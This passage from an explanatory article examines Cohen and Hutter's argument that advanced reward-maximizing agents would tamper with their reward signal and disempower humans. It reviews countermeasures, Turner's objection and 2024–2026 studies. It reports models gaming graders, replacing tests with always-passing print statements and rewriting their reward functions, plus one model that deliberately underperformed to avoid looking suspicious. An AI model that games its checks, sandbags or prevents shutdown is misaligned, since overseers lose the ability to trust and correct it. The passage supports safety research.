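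| 4. Testing the models costs little | Depends on the environment and the discount weights | A short horizon |
| 5. Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Depends on the environment | Sealing it in a room with its operator |
| 6. It defeats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | Only if it already knows the game | Limiting its abilities |

None of the six is a theorem about trained systems. Even for AIXI, the third, fourth and fifth depend on details that its definition leaves open. The sixth can fail if AIXI has to learn the game, because AIXI may stop exploring too early.

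The third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the box shows 0.7, and preparing the test takes ten steps, during which the number falls to 0.6. If the proximal model is right, the agent then gets 1 at every later step. If the distal model is right, the reward returns to 0.7. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the test is worthwhile if the probability $p$ of the proximal model satisfies

$$p \;>\; \frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{3\,\gamma^{10}}.$$

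The threshold is 62% for a discount factor of 0.9, 3.5% for 0.99 and 0.34% for 0.999. An agent with a factor of 0.5 would never run the test. Under the universal prior, the agent with a factor of 0.999 would run the test even if the proximal model took eight more bits to describe than the distal one.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "Winning gives reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes a computer on Earth whose verdict someone could alter. If the second hypothesis took 100 more bits to describe, a test like the one above would be worthwhile only for an agent with an effective horizon of more than $10^{30}$ steps.

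Although holding up a sheet of paper is harmless in itself, Cohen argues that operators who noticed the agent doing it would shut the agent down, so the plan with the highest expected reward also stops them from interfering. The agent could then keep using resources to make its reward more secure, for example by building defences against comets. An agent that discounts the future would do this only if a comet might arrive within its effective horizon. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that leaves people with none for growing food. Writing in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

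### Blocking the argument

Removing an agent's world model does not by itself prevent tampering. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per step and tampering, which always remains possible, yields 1. AIQI has no world model, but if its designers set it to come within 0.1 of the optimal value, it must eventually tamper, because honest work falls 0.3 short.

Labelling some rewards as false may not help either. Suppose the operators press a button whenever something blocks the camera, to tell the agent to ignore that reward. The agent can then adopt a slightly more complex proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen is open to research on whether designers could make the proximal model so complex that the agent would never consider it.

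A short horizon gives an agent less reason to experiment and little time for a takeover. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour of rewards. But the agent might tamper with the clock that ends the hour, so designers would also have to consider how quickly it could do so.

Cohen's work on boxed agents, which includes BoMAI, combines a limited horizon with isolation. An operator enters a sealed room, exchanges text with the agent and rewards it for useful answers. The agent maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might flatter or manipulate the operator to get them, but it gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving. It can still learn from every earlier session. The proposal depends on engineers building a room that prevents the agent from influencing anything outside during the session.

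Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which defers to a mentor when its own options look bad, violates the second assumption. Cohen would prefer that developers use only imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. No human has ever taken over the world, so a good imitator should not predict that one would.

Quantilization could make an imitator more capable by having it copy only the best of what a person might do. But Cohen points out that an imitator may give a strange action a one-in-a-million chance just because it cannot rule the action out. An extreme quantilizer, which selects the best one-in-a-trillion fraction of behaviour, could then choose that action if its expected reward were high enough. A possible solution is an imitator whose action probabilities add up to less than 1, and which asks for more demonstrations with the remaining probability.

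Replacing the reward with examples of human behaviour creates a similar ambiguity. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's goal from their actions. It could conclude that the goal was to help people or to have human-like actions recorded on its machine. In the second case, the agent would have a reason to seize the machine.

Cohen also doubts that other AI systems could act as guards. If the guards also maximize reward, a more capable agent could offer them permanent maximum reward for staying out of its way. This argument assumes that the guards would tamper if they could, so it does not apply to guards built in one of the safer ways.

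### Do trained systems try to maximize reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that trained agents do not try to maximize reward. In the training methods Turner analysed in 2022, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. For example, rewarding a robot for putting trash in a bin may strengthen its tendency to notice trash and pick it up without making it want reward. If the robot later learns that a button produces the reward, it has no reason to press the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care less about trash.

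Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it equally favours everything that goes along with reward. If a cleaning robot gets a reward exactly when trash enters the bin, the training data fit a desire for clean floors as well as they fit a desire for reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would maximize reward but doubts that training produces anything like AIXI.

Cohen's reply concerns agents that must discover new goals as they work. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may then be able to interfere with that observation. An assistant that learns from hearing "perfect, that's great" may likewise be able to interfere with that feedback. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent would maximize reward far better than any person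 without trying to.

Turner and Cohen disagree less about narrow tasks. Turner would describe a chess program as simply wanting to win, while Cohen would describe it as certain that reward comes from winning, but Cohen considers the two descriptions equivalent. The disagreement matters most for systems that keep receiving information about their goals after training. Cohen's video-game argument does not apply to agents that no longer receive rewards or any substitute for them, although Cohen expects such agents to be less useful.

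Hear This Idea's hosts raise evolution as a possible counterexample, since it selected people for having descendants but most people do not make that their goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations and correct such gaps before they arise.

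Another objection is that computation is limited, so an agent far weaker than AIXI might never find a way to secure its reward. Cohen considers it extremely unlikely that a sufficiently advanced agent is that hard to build, but thinks it could plausibly take another 80 years. The argument requires only that the agent think of the test and be able to defeat the people who would stop it, not that it compute AIXI's policy.

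Embeddedness is less of a problem for the first part of the argument, because the box, the camera and the wires are all outside the agent, so even AIXI's dualistic model can represent them. Embeddedness matters more for the prediction that the agent would secure its reward permanently, which requires protecting its own hardware. An agent that could not learn how its hardware affects its choices might damage itself first. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work on embedded universal agents as addressing AIXI's inability to represent itself, but that work does not establish that such agents would carry out the takeover Cohen describes.

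### Evidence from trained models

Turner's 2022 analysis did not cover models that had already learned from large amounts of text. Turner has since acknowledged that such models may have thoughts about reward from the start, and that further training could strengthen those thoughts. Whether it does so has to be settled empirically.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. A model that seeks a high score from its automated grader usually behaves like one that pursues what its developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed the grader would reward.

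They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
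|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version followed the grader in both cases, and the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The models' tendency to follow the grader on coding style, where neither choice was better, also rose on average across 14 evaluations.

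To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the retrained version.

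These results count against any general claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to how they are rewarded. They do not show that the models value reward for its own sake, because the measure also counts models that please their grader to achieve something else. The results cover only the tasks tested, and the released version of o3 may behave differently because it had safety training.

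They also only partly support Cohen's argument. The models acted on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is related to the first assumption. But they got those beliefs from documents, so they did not have to design an experiment to find out where reward comes from. They tried to satisfy the grader and had no opportunity to seize permanent control of it.

Other experiments do give models a way to tamper. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could edit the program that graded their code. They learned to replace the real tests with print statements that always passed. This resembles the delusion box, but the experimenters deliberately gave the models access to the grading program.

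*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to exploit. Some models later rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did this in less than 1% of trials in the new environments, but further training to be harmless did not eliminate the behavior. The review describes the training as artificial and leaves open whether models would do the same under natural conditions.

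Low rates of tampering do not refute Cohen's argument. An agent that plans far ahead should avoid tampering if people would notice and shut it down, so Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to prevent the shutdown. Some models already consider how their behaviour will look. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

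Frequent, obvious cheating would not confirm the argument either, because a short-sighted system that optimizes for a high score on its current task would also be expected to cheat this way. A more direct test would give a model with long-term goals a chance to tamper that it believed nobody could detect or reverse.
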